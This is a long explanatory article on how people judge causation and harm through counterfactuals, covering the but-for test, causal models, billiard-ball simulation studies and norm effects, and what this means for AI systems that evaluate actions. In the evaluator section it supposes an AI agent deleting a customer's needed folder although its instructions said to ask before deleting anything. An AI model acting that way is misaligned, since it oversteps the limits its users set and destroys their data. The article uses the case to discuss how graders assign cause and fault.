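# How People Judge Causation and Harm by Comparing What Happened with What Might Have Happened, and What This Means for AI Evaluators

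## What are people judging when they say that something caused a harm?

Causal judgment is deciding that one event brought about another, such as that a spark started a fire or that a drug killed a patient. People rely on it when they punish, compensate and try to prevent further accidents. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have all studied how people do it, and much of that work concerns the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different ("if the driver had braked, the child would have lived"). *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026), a review of experiments on how people imagine alternatives to reality, reports that people rate an event as more of a cause when they can imagine that the outcome would not have happened without it. Imagined alternatives also raise or lower people's judgments of blame, responsibility and deserved punishment. Engineers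 now use AI systems to assess actions for harm, so it matters what the human judgments consist of and whether a machine should reproduce them.

### Five questions

Suppose a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong tablets. The patient's son gives her one, as the label directs, and she spends a week in hospital. Someone who says "the pharmacist caused this" could be answering any of five questions.

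- Was the event a cause at all? The pharmacist's mistake was a cause, and so was the son's giving her the tablet, since she would have stayed well without either. Philosophers call this the question of actual causation.
- Was it the main cause? Most people would probably name the mistake and leave the son out. Causal selection is the practice of singling out one of several necessary events as "the" cause.
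- Who is responsible? Responsibility here means having to answer for the outcome. The owner of the pharmacy may have to pay for the treatment even if she was abroad that week.
- Who is to blame? Blame adds a criticism of the person. If the manufacturer had packed the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled box, the pharmacist would still have caused the illness, but nobody could fault him for it.
- Was anyone harmed? Suppose the doctors who treated the patient also found an early tumour that would otherwise have killed her. The tablets still made her ill, yet she is better off than she would have been without them.

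Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. By this definition, the mistake in the tumour case did the patient no harm overall. Some readers will find this hard to accept because she spent a week in hospital, and philosophers dispute the account partly for such reasons. Computer scientists have nonetheless used the same kind of comparison to build formal definitions of harm for machines.

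Some philosophers have doubted that asking which cause is the main one deserves serious attention. A fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a spark, yet people call the spark the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that the real cause is the whole set of antecedents and that nobody has a philosophical right to give the name to one of them alone. It also quotes David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation shaped the modern debate, dismissing the selection of causes as "invidious discrimination". Hitchcock and Knobe reply that a person who knows how each event depends on the others can already predict what would follow from any change, so the word "cause" would add nothing if it marked every necessary event alike.

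### The but-for test and where it fails

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts first ask whether the defendant's act was a "cause in fact" and then whether it was a "proximate" or legal cause, a looser notion that excludes remote, freakish or coincidental connections. In one English case, a man stabbed a woman who then refused, on religious grounds, the medical treatment that would have saved her. Whether he legally caused her death is a question of proximate cause, and legal theorists disagree about whether courts answer such questions by finding facts or by making policy.

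The main test for cause in fact is the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Burrage v. United States*, Justice Scalia (2014) illustrated it with a baseball game. If the first batter hits a home run and his team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but nobody would say so if the team won 5–2. The case concerned Joshua Banka, who died in 2010 after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years where death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that a contribution was not enough, because "results from" requires a but-for cause. Even a clear test may therefore not settle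 a case, because the evidence may not show what would have happened otherwise.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. As Scalia acknowledged, the 1–0 victory resulted equally from skilful pitching, the coach's choice of batting order and the league's decision to schedule the game. The test treats all of these alike, so it cannot identify the main cause.

The test also excludes too many causes, as cases of overdetermination and preemption show. In overdetermination, each of two events is enough on its own to bring about the outcome. For example, two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. The house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second, so the test, applied strictly, makes neither fire a cause. In preemption, one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about. Hitchcock and Knobe describe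 an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while an accomplice, Backup, stands ready to do it if Assassin does not. The victim would have died anyway, yet Assassin, not Backup, plainly killed him.

Lawyers have tried to fix the test in several ways. One is to describe the outcome more exactly, by asking whether the defendant's fire was necessary for the house to burn when, where and how it did. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that with enough detail, almost everything becomes a cause of everything. Another way, which the American Law Institute adopted in its first two summaries of tort law, is to ask whether the act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This gives the intuitively right result for the two fires, mainly because the wording is vague enough to let people rely on their intuition.

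People's intuitions about what caused a harm may include judgments about blame. Henry Edgerton, a legal scholar who wrote in the 1920s, noted that when two culpable people had each set a fire, the courts of his day treated both as causes of the loss. When only one fire had a culpable origin and the other was natural or innocent, the courts held that the culpable person had not caused the loss, even though the flames did the same thing in both situations. Today a culpable fire-setter is almost always liable in both situations, but the older rule shows how an opinion about fault can change the answer to what looks like a question of fact.

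Psychologists have also objected to the but-for test. In *Causation, the Law, and Mental Models*, Johnson-Laird and Bucciarelli (2023) argue that it "errs in both omission and commission" and propose replacing it with separate tests for what causes an outcome and what merely enables it.

### Causal models

A causal model makes these cases easier to handle. It is a list of variables, each standing for something that could have gone one way or another, with a rule that fixes the value of each. The poisoning, in a version somewhat simpler than Hitchcock and Knobe's, needs four variables, which take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

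- A: Assassin poisons the drink. In fact A = 1.
- R: Backup stands ready. In fact R = 1.
- B: Backup poisons the drink. The rule is B = R × (1 − A), so he acts only if he is ready and Assassin has not acted.
- D: the victim dies. The rule is that D equals the larger of A and B.

With A = 1 and R = 1, the rules give B = 0 and D = 1, which is what happened. To find out what would have happened if Assassin had held back, we set A to 0, keep every other rule the same and work through the list again. This gives B = 1 and D = 1, so the victim still dies, killed by Backup. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work gave the method its standard form, calls such a change a "surgical intervention" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001, revised 2024). The rules run in one direction, so changing an effect does not change its cause. If an antidote saves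 the victim, D becomes 0 but A stays at 1.

So far the model only reproduces the failure of the but-for test. The usual remedy is to change the suspected cause while holding everything off the path from it to the outcome at its actual value. Backup did not poison the drink, so B stays at 0. Setting A to 0 then makes D equal to 0, which means the victim lives if Assassin does not act, so Assassin's act counts as a cause. To test Backup's readiness, we hold A at 1. Changing R from 1 to 0 leaves D at 1, so his readiness did not cause the death.

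This approach does not work for the two fires. If we hold the second fire fixed, the house burns down with or without the first. To count both fires as causes, we have to ask whether each would have made a difference without the other. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a family of theories that work in a similar way, testing for dependence in a "normalized" version of the situation where more normal features replace the abnormal ones. Applying these theories requires deciding which features are abnormal.

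Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *Causation in legal and moral reasoning*, argue that ordinary people use something like causal models to work out what happened and to assign responsibility and blame.

### Two kinds of norm

"Normal" has two meanings. A statistical norm is what usually happens, such as the typical temperature for the time of year. A prescriptive norm is what a rule, duty or moral standard requires, such as not interrupting a speaker during a talk. Hitchcock and Knobe include moral rules, institutional policies, and standards for how machines and bodily organs should function among prescriptive norms. A driver who speeds on a road where everyone speeds follows the statistical norm but breaks the prescriptive one.

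A woman goes on holiday, her gardener fails to water her flowers, and the flowers die. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but few people call the Queen's failure a cause. The gardener, unlike the Queen, had a duty to water them and usually did. Philosophers disagree about whether the Queen's omission was not a cause, or was a cause that nobody has a reason to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both views.

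Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people merge the two kinds of norm, what usually happens and what ought to happen, into one overall sense of how normal an event is, perhaps because each is a rough guide to the other. What most people do is seldom terrible, and people often do what they should. Researchers have tested this psychological claim with stories, such as one about a professor who takes a pen against his department's rules.

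### How researchers study these judgments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants read a short story or watch a video, then rate how far they agree with a statement about it. The researcher changes one detail between groups. In the pharmacy story, for example, half the participants might read that the pharmacist skipped a required check and half that he carried it out, and everyone would rate their agreement with "the pharmacist caused the illness" from 1 to 7. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, researchers can attribute a reliable difference between the average ratings to the changed detail.

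Some experiments use a game instead of a story so that the researcher can set the probabilities exactly. In *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026), a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with two or more coloured balls. The chances of drawing a coloured ball from the three urns were 5, 50 and 95 per cent. The study recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries through Prolific and analysed the answers of the 356 who passed a comprehension question and had no missing data. Participants played ten rounds, then watched a fictitious player draw three coloured balls. For each urn, they rated a sentence such as "John won because he drew a colored ball from box A" from 1 to 9. Ratings were highest for the 50 per cent urn, although all three balls had contributed equally to the win.

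This kind of experiment isolates one factor well, but its results do not transfer easily to real harms. Paid volunteers who answer in English on a website do not represent people in general, let alone judges. The cases are also invented, so participants know every fact and the rule that connects them, and their answers have no consequences. In Burrage's trial, by contrast, two experts could not tell the jury what would have happened without the heroin, and a prison term of at least 20 years depended on the verdict.

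People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Byrne describes a story in which a man drives home by an unusual route and a drunk driver swerves into him. People tend to say that the crash would not have happened if he had taken his regular route, but they name the drunk driver when asked for the cause. In another of her examples, a friend picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder sum and fails to solve it in 30 seconds. People who completed "it wouldn't have happened if…" mostly mentioned her choice of envelope, while those who completed "it happened because…" mentioned the time limit and the lack of pen and paper as often as the choice. The order of questions can also shift ratings. In the urn experiment, participants gave lower ratings to single draws if they had already judged pairs of draws, though the pattern across the urns stayed the same.

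Ratings may also fail to reflect what participants believe about causation. A participant who agrees that a rule-breaker "caused the problem" may mean that he deserves the blame, or may believe that an innocent person caused it but find that odd to say. Hitchcock and Knobe take this possibility seriously, and much of the dispute over the experiments is about which of the five questions participants thought they were answering.

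### What an AI evaluator is

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges whether an action, by a person or another AI, caused or would cause harm. Some evaluators grade conduct afterward. For example, a company might use a language model to read the record of what an AI agent did on a customer's computer and judge whether the agent's conduct was acceptable. Other evaluators assess actions beforehand. The agent proposes an action, and a second model must estimate its harm before the action can go ahead.

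Suppose the record shows that the agent deleted a folder the customer needed, a few minutes before a scheduled clean-up would have deleted it anyway. A grader that relied on the plain but-for test would conclude that the agent did not cause the loss, and would clear the agent much as it would clear Assassin. Suppose also that the customer had typed the wrong folder name, and that the agent had instructions to ask before deleting anything. The grader then has to judge which of these events was the main cause and whether the agent was at fault, and it can't judge either from the loss of the folder alone.

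A gate has to estimate the harm of an action before it happens, when there is nobody to blame yet. For example, an agent might ask permission to shut down an overheating server, which would cut off its customers for an hour. Compared with a server that keeps running, the shutdown harms them. But if the server would otherwise burn out and stay down for a week, the shutdown spares them six days and 23 hours without service. The gate's estimate depends on which of these futures it compares the shutdown with.

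## Do people imagine what would have happened otherwise?

An evaluator that weighs an hour's shutdown against a burnt-out server has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Psychologists disagree about whether people do something similar when they judge causes. Counterfactual theorists hold that people compare what happened with what would have happened without the candidate cause. Process theorists hold that people attend only to what did happen, and check whether a physical quantity such as force or momentum passed from the cause to the effect. When a stone breaks a bottle, both theories predict that people will call the stone the cause, since it struck the glass and the bottle would have stayed whole without it. To test the theories, researchers need scenes for which they predict different judgments, and many of the best ones involve billiard balls. A written story has to state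 what would have happened otherwise, so a researcher can't tell whether readers would have thought of it themselves. Videos of colliding balls avoid this problem because they leave viewers to work it out.

### The counterfactual simulation model

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, turn the counterfactual theory into a model that predicts numbers. Suppose a grey ball hits a red ball, and the red ball then rolls through a gate in the wall. Did the grey ball cause it to go through? According to the model, a viewer reaches her answer like this:

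1. She watches the clip and takes in the paths of both balls, the position of the walls and the outcome.
2. In imagination, she removes the grey ball and leaves everything else as it was.
3. She runs the scene forward from the moment when the balls would have collided, using her everyday sense of how objects move.
4. She compares the imagined outcome with the real one. The surer she is that they differ, the more strongly she agrees that the grey ball caused the red one to go through.

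She can't be certain where the red ball would have gone, and the model represents her uncertainty as noise. A physics program of the kind that drives video games plays the scene without the grey ball, and at each time step it nudges the red ball's direction by a small random angle. Gerstenberg and colleagues run this 1,000 times for each clip. In one clip the red ball missed the gate, but it went through in 572 of the 1,000 runs without the grey ball. The model therefore puts the probability that the grey ball made the difference at about 0.57, and predicts a middling rating for "the grey ball prevented it from going through". In symbols, for a candidate cause C, an actual outcome e and an imagined outcome e′:

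W = P(e′ ≠ e | what happened, C removed)

The removal adapts Pearl's surgical intervention, but takes an object out of a simulated scene instead of resetting a variable. The researchers choose the size of the nudges to match people's answers to direct questions about what would have happened. They also assume that viewers already know how balls move, so the model does not explain how people learn about causes. Nor does it explain why people describing the cause of a fire mention the spark and leave out the oxygen, because the experimenters name the candidate causes in advance.

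### Four ways of making a difference

If we asked only whether the victim would have died without Assassin, we would conclude that Assassin was not a cause, since the victim dies either way. The model therefore first compares the real and imagined outcomes in full detail, including exactly when and where the target ball arrived. If removing a ball would have changed any of these details, the ball was a cause. The model then scores the ball on four aspects of causation to estimate to what extent it was the main cause.

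- Whether-causation: without the ball, the target would have missed the gate (or gone in, if it actually missed).
- How-causation: a tiny shift in the ball's starting position would have changed exactly when or where the target arrived.
- Sufficient-causation: with every other candidate gone, the ball would still have made the difference.
- Robust-causation: the ball would still have made the difference if the other candidates had started from slightly different positions.

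How-causation is either 0 or 1, and the other aspects are probabilities. One of the clips shows how they come apart. A target ball and a middle ball both lie still. A starter ball rolls in and hits the middle ball, which hits the target, which goes through the gate. The model gives these scores:

| Aspect | Starter ball | Middle ball |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| How | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | 0.67 | 0 |
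| Robust | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Nothing would have moved without the starter, so its whether-score is 1. Without the middle ball, the starter would have rolled on and probably knocked the target in by itself, though it failed to do so in about a third of the noisy runs. Force passed through both balls, so shifting either one would have changed the details of the target's arrival. The middle ball scores 0 for sufficiency because it would have stayed where it was without the starter. Its robustness is low for a similar reason. If the starter had come in at a slightly different place, the target would probably have stayed out whether or not the middle ball was there.

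The model adds the scores together:

responsibility = α + D × (β₁W + β₂H + β₃S + β₄R)

D is the probability that the ball passes the sensitive test, and W, H, S and R are the four aspects. The βs are weights and α is a baseline. Two balls can both score high, because the formula does not divide a fixed amount of causation between them. The researchers estimate the weights from participants' ratings instead of deriving them from the theory. This makes a good fit easier to get, so the comparison with rival models matters more than the fit.

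### The billiard-ball experiments

In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips and judged whether the red ball would have gone through the gate without the grey one. Another 41 judged how much the grey ball had caused or prevented the outcome. The two groups' average answers for each clip correlated at 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But what actually happened also differed from clip to clip, so a process theorist could still try to explain the causal judgments by those differences.

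The next experiment removed that possibility with pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In both clips of one pair, the grey ball knocks the red ball through the gate with the same force. In one clip, a brick lies across the red ball's original path and would have blocked it without the collision. In the other, the brick is out of the way, and the red ball would have gone in anyway. Other pairs used a teleport that could carry the red ball from an entrance to an exit. The teleport was on in one clip and off in the other, so every object was in the same place in both.

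Eighty-two people rated 18 such clips on a scale from "prevented" to "caused". They rated the grey ball as a cause when the brick would have blocked the red ball, and gave it much lower ratings when the red ball's way was clear. Whether the red ball went through the middle of the gate or barely got in made little or no difference. Each participant also judged what would have happened without the grey ball, and the noisy simulation matched those answers better than exact physics did (a correlation of 0.96 against 0.86).

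The order of the questions mattered, however. When people answered the counterfactual questions first, their average answers correlated with their average causal ratings at 0.99. When people rated causes first, the correlation was 0.92, and they gave the grey ball somewhat more credit in a few clips where the red ball would have gone in, or nearly gone in, without it. Gerstenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the counterfactual questions came with feedback, a replay without the grey ball, so people who started with them knew more by the time they judged causes. The other is that the questions may have drawn attention to whether the grey ball made a difference, while people who had not yet seen them gave more weight to how the red ball got there. On either explanation, asking the counterfactual questions first contributed to the near-perfect correlation.

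A third experiment used 32 clips with two candidate balls and a target. Eighty people judged what would have happened without one of the candidates, and 41 others rated how responsible each candidate was for the outcome. The word "responsible" could imply blame if the candidates were people, but a repeat with "caused" and "prevented" gave closely matching ratings. The researchers compared three versions of their model with a rival model that used ten features of what actually happened, such as whether a ball touched the target, how fast it was moving and whether it passed on any force. The features came from a list of clues to causation by the psychologist Peter White.

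| Model | Correlation with average ratings | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether only | 0.61 | 21.3 |
| Whether and how | 0.82 | 15.5 |
| Whether, how and sufficient | 0.87 | 13.1 |
| Ten features of what happened | 0.77 | 17.2 |

The three-aspect version predicted people's judgments better than the ten visible features did, with fewer adjustable numbers. But the whether-only version, which is the plain but-for test with uncertainty added, predicted them worse than the features did when more than one cause was present. The experiment gives no separate evidence for robustness, because in these clips it varied almost exactly with whether-causation and the researchers left it out.

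The estimated weights were about 29 for whether, 25 for how and 32 for sufficient, with a baseline of 11. With these weights, the formula gives about 87 to the starter ball in the chain and 46 to the middle ball. In the billiard equivalent of the two fires, two balls strike the target together and either alone would have sent it in. The formula gives each ball about 68, close to the roughly 66 each gets when both are needed. Participants also rated the two situations similarly.

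The three-aspect model predicted individuals' ratings less well than average ratings. Its median correlation with one person's ratings was 0.64, although it still fit 39 of the 41 participants best. The researchers sorted people into two clusters. One cared mostly about how the target got there and gave the middle ball in the chain about as much responsibility as the starter. The other cared more about whether-causation and sufficiency and gave the middle ball less.

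### What a process theory can absorb

Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model is the best-known psychological version of the process theory. In one example, a toy boat in a pool is heading away from a cone when fans at the side push it into the cone. For Wolff, the fans caused the boat to hit the cone because the boat had no tendency to go there, the fans' force pointed a different way from the boat's own, and the boat reached the cone. If the boat was already heading for the cone and the fans blew from behind, they merely enabled it to get there. Wolff's participants chose between words like "caused" and "enabled" much as the model predicted, and the model defines these words without counterfactuals.

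The brick and teleport clips are hard for this theory to explain, because the forces are the same in each pair but the ratings differ. A defender who says that the red ball's "tendency" depends on what stands in its way is already making a claim about what would have happened, because the ball never reached the brick. Wolff and two colleagues later added "virtual forces", which would have acted if the situation had been different, to cover harm by omission and more complex interactions, but they maintained that simple cases need no counterfactuals.

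An experiment by Chang, which Gerstenberg and colleagues describe, also favours the counterfactual side. A toy train knocked down a house of cards after a person had either pushed the train or opened a gate that would have stopped it. Only pushing transfers force, but whether the person pushed the train or opened the gate made no difference to the ratings. People gave higher ratings when the house would have stayed up without the person's action than when a second train would have knocked it down anyway. Earlier experiments by Shultz, with adults and children from several cultures, favoured the opposing view. His participants cared about whether there was a plausible mechanism and largely ignored cues such as the timing of events.

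Process theorists can accept much of the billiard evidence. The score for how-causation is the same variable as the transfer of force in the ten-feature model, where it was by far the strongest predictor. Gerstenberg and colleagues define it by a counterfactual (what if the ball had started slightly to one side?), but its success in predicting ratings supports a process theory equally well. A process theory also easily explains preemption. In one clip, a ball knocks the target through the gate a moment before a second ball would have done the same. Almost every participant rated the early ball close to the maximum and the late ball zero. The formula gives the early ball about 75 and the late ball about 11, because people usually care whether the target would have gone in anyway, and here it probably would have.

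The researchers call this problem unsolved. They consider whether people leave the late ball out of their mental picture because it did nothing. But the brick did nothing either, and its position greatly changed the ratings. Perhaps people ignore inactive causes but not inactive obstacles, though no experiment here tests that.

### Where people look

Eye movements may show how people reach the judgments they give as ratings. For *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded where people looked while watching 18 clips of two balls colliding. Of the 40 participants, the researchers analysed the ten in each of three groups whose recordings had the fewest gaps. The first group judged whether the red ball would have gone through the gate without the other ball. The second judged whether the other ball caused or prevented the outcome, and their instructions did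 not mention alternatives. The third judged only what happened, such as whether the red ball went through the middle of the gate.

The researchers counted the glances that landed near the path the red ball would have taken without the collision. Before the balls met, these made up 6 per cent of glances in the outcome group, 22 per cent in the counterfactual group and 23 per cent in the causal group, whose members had to judge a cause and had not been asked to think about that path. A second analysis found the same pattern using a statistical model that sorted glances moment by moment into seven kinds, up to the clip's outcome.

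This pattern counts against the claim that people attend only to what happens, but it leaves open whether the imagining produces the judgment or only accompanies it. Gerstenberg and colleagues report two links between the glances and the ratings. People looked along the missing path more often when the imagined outcome was close, and they gave less extreme ratings on those clips. How much a person looked there also correlated at 0.79 with how well the simulation model predicted that person's ratings. Each finding is based on only ten people.

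Both links could arise even if viewers didn't use simulation to reach their verdicts. A viewer might glance along the path because she is unsure, then reach her verdict in some other way. The glances also came before the collision, when there was no outcome yet to compare, so strictly speaking, viewers were predicting where the red ball would go if nothing hit it. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that viewers knew a causal question was coming and were working out the comparison they would need to answer it.

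Showing that simulation produces the judgment would require disrupting the simulation, perhaps with a second task that occupies the viewer's visual imagination, and finding that the ratings change. Neither eye-tracking study described here did this. The brick experiment comes closest, because moving the brick changed what would have happened and the ratings changed with it, which shows that judgments depend on the alternative. It is less certain that people find the alternative by simulating the scene, since a viewer who notices a brick across the path can conclude "blocked" without picturing any motion. Noisy simulation predicts people's answers better than exact physics does, which is some evidence that people simulate, but a rule of thumb that treats near misses as uncertain would also give graded answers.

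### Looking at a blank screen

Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2022) addressed the objection about timing in *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning*. They point out that while objects are moving, a glance ahead could reflect ordinary anticipation, a rule of thumb or fast visual processing, so they recorded people's eye movements after the event, when there was nothing left to see.

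Forty-one people recruited at Duke University and nearby played a simple game. Some controlled a ball and tried to score, and others controlled a goalkeeper and tried to block it. On each of 48 trials, the player chose left or right, watched the result and then saw one of three prompts. "Remember" meant picturing what had just happened, "What if?" meant picturing the opposite move, and "Cause" meant thinking about how the player's move had produced the result. Players followed the prompt while looking at a blank screen. Because the prompt came after the video, it could not affect how people watched. The real and alternative paths led to different sides of the screen.

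Players who controlled the ball looked more at the places where the objects would have gone on "Cause" trials than on "Remember" trials, whether the ball had scored or missed. They also still looked at the places where the objects had actually gone, as would be expected if they were comparing the two outcomes. Among players who controlled the goalkeeper, however, the increase at the alternative locations was not statistically reliable, and an unpredicted increase appeared in another corner of the screen. Krasich and colleagues suspect that the study was too small to detect the effect in this group, where the relevant areas of the screen were smaller.

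The design addresses anticipation but weakens the evidence in other ways. The instructions encouraged players to form a visual image, and the "Cause" trials were mixed with trials that told them to picture the alternative, so the glances were less spontaneous than those in the 2017 study. Players also gave high causal ratings whatever the outcome and whichever side they played, which left little variation for the eye movements to explain. The study shows that people can picture an alternative while they think about a cause, but not that players who pictured it more clearly judged differently.

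### Same facts, different alternatives

Everyone has roughly the same sense of how a billiard ball rolls, so billiard-ball examples can hide disagreement about what would have happened otherwise. For a public policy, such disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can replay events without the policy. *Calculated Comparisons* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2024) tested whether people who accept the same account of what happened can reach opposite conclusions about its cause. Its two preregistered studies included 480 people in total, half students at one US university and half a more politically mixed group of US adults.

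In the first study, 240 participants read about a new virus in five places. Hawaii introduced "Policy A" on day 5 and its cases fell at once. Oregon, California, Hokkaido in Japan and Te Waipounamu in New Zealand did nothing. In one version of the graph, cases kept rising in the two US states and fell in the two islands. Some participants read that scientists expected the virus to follow similar paths within the United States, and others read the same claim about islands. A reader in the first group would infer that Hawaii's cases would have kept rising without the policy, and a reader in the second that they would have fallen anyway. (Another version of the graph swapped the labels, so that neither kind of place always favoured the policy.)

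Participants then rated how likely it was that Policy A had caused the fall, from 0 to 100. When the recommended comparison suggested that cases would have kept rising, both samples gave an average rating of 75. When it suggested that cases would have fallen, the students averaged 52 and the other adults 40. Ratings differed even more depending on what participants imagined would have happened without the policy. Those who thought cases would have been worse gave average ratings of about 80, while those who thought cases would have fallen anyway averaged 32 among the students and 24 among the other adults. Fewer than one in five participants explained their answer only by what had happened in Hawaii.

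The participants saw the same case numbers but heard different expert opinions about which places resembled Hawaii, and it was reasonable to act on those opinions. A smaller study of 43 students left out the expert opinions. In its story, a Pennsylvania town evacuated during an insect infestation, and participants favored other Pennsylvania towns over towns in Southeast Asia as comparisons, without being prompted. Choosing the closest comparison is sensible, but people can still disagree about which one is closest. For example, Hawaii can be compared with other states or with other islands. People were also somewhat less ready to accept a comparison that went against their views on public mandates. A person and an AI evaluator could disagree in the same way about the deleted folder, if one assumes that the clean-up would have run on time and the other assumes that the customer would have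 cancelled it.

People can also exploit this by choosing which comparison to show. In the second study, another 240 participants imagined being a politician who firmly believed either that Policy A worked or that it did not, and chose a graph to show on the evening news. Ninety-one per cent of the students and 61 per cent of the other adults picked a graph with only one pair of comparison places, usually a pair that supported their assigned belief. About half of those who chose selectively argued that their places were more relevant, although nothing in this version of the story said so. Thirty-five per cent of the non-student adults showed all the data, and one of them said that leaving some out would be "using partial data in order to lie".

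## Why do people pick the unusual event as the cause?

People call the spark, rather than the oxygen, the cause of a fire, and psychologists have tried to explain this by looking at how normal each event was. Their standard example comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders to the professors. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

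Each participant rated one of two sentences from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Cause and Norm* reports average ratings of 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem". Only the professor broke a rule, which may explain the gap. The but-for test can't explain it, because the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had left one. Habit can't explain it either, because professors and administrative assistants both usually take pens.

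Professors and assistants also differ in status, which might affect the ratings. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two later experiments. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, and participants became significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In Roxborough and Cumby's version, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. People still tended to name the professor as the cause, although his taking a pen was the more usual event. The rule outweighed the habit in this story, but it may not in others.

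Unusual events can have the same effect even when they break no rule. Icard and colleagues imagine a place where people strike matches regularly but a fire starts only on the rare occasions when oxygen is present. In that case, people should be more inclined to call the oxygen a cause. When several events are all needed for an outcome, people rate the unusual one as more of a cause, a pattern researchers call abnormal inflation.

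Abnormal inflation also appears when people judge an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (2021), Henne, O'Neill and colleagues showed 275 people videos in which two balls collided and one rolled towards a goal, past a paddle that could block its way. Before each video, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it did. The video stopped before the ball arrived, and participants chose what "will cause the ball to reach the goal". They chose the collision more often when it broke the rule, and the paddle more often when the paddle broke the rule. But the experimenters stated the rule, quizzed participants on it and repeated it just before each video, so some people may have picked whatever they had been repeatedly reminded of.

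### When either event is enough

In the pen story, the outcome needed both events. Icard and colleagues asked what happens when either alone would have been enough. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Suzy is always supposed to be there, while Billy is supposed to be there in some versions and has orders to stay out in others. The versions also differ in whether the detector goes off when at least one person is in the room or only when two people are. Participants rated the statement "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 to 7.

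The experiment also used three other stories of the same form, in which Billy ignored a signal, broke company policy or stole from a friend. Its results are based on 426 people's answers. Another experiment, based on 370 people's answers, used unlikely events instead of forbidden actions. The table gives the average ratings of the event that varied.

| | Event broke the norm | Event kept the norm |
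|---|---|---|
| Rules, both events needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules, either event enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency, both events needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency, either event enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Breaking the norm raised the rating when both events were needed, but lowered it when either was enough. The second effect is called abnormal deflation, in which people rate an unusual event as less of a cause when any one of several events is enough for the outcome. This is hard to explain if people simply treat whoever they blame as the cause, because Billy did something wrong in both situations. Icard and colleagues use abnormal deflation in the dispute over whether the norm effect is a bias.

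Deflation was weaker than inflation in both experiments. In the experiment on frequency, the researchers excluded 110 of the 480 recruits for answering a check question wrongly, so the averages describe only people who understood how the events combined. Inflation was smaller in the one story where breaking the rule had a good result, a car that started. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may also be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

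*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example of deflation. If either of two committees can approve a professor's application on its own, and both do, people judge the committee that seldom approves anything to be less of a cause than the other. The paper also points out that most experiments had compared only "rare" with "common", which reveals little about how ratings change as probabilities change gradually.

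### How one person's violation lowers another's rating

An unusual event can also make other events seem like less of a cause. When the detector needed two people, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy had orders to stay out than if he was supposed to be there, although she did the same thing in both cases. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) named this effect in *Causal superseding* and showed it in four experiments, one of which used non-moral norms.

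Their explanation relies on sufficiency. Suzy's arrival sets off the detector only if someone else is in the room. If Billy should not have been there, people readily imagine the room without him, and her arrival no longer seems enough. The explanation also predicts that Billy's violation should not matter when one person is enough to trigger the detector, because Suzy would have triggered it whether or not he came. In that version, his violation made no difference to how people rated her as a cause.

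Kominsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a board game. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and he wins only if he gets heads and a high enough total. He gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants gave the coin less credit for the win when he needed a total above 11, which is very unlikely, than when he needed a total above 2. The difference disappeared when either heads or a high enough total was enough to win.

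### Two models of the ratings

Two models try to reproduce these patterns with a formula. Both assume that people imagine many alternative versions of the situation and check how the outcome varies across them. Konuk and colleagues describe the procedure for imagining each alternative:

1. For each event, keep what actually happened with probability s.
2. Otherwise, redraw the event from its prior, the probability it had beforehand.
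3. Apply the rule that connects the events to the outcome.

The imagined alternatives stay close to what happened when s is near 1 and reflect only what was likely beforehand when s is 0. For example, if an event with a prior probability of 0.1 happened and s is 0.5, the event also happens in 55 per cent of the imagined alternatives (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1).

Icard and colleagues treat the prior as a measure of how readily people imagine an event, so that it covers forbidden events as well as rare ones. They assume that people more readily imagine events that are common or follow the rules. *Cause and Norm* describes some independent evidence for this, an experiment by Read in which people completed the sentence "The outcome would have been different if…" about a card game. They were much more likely to imagine a stronger losing hand than a weaker winning one. But nobody knows exactly how people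 combine frequency and rules into one number, so a researcher who models a forbidden action has to guess the prior or estimate it from the ratings.

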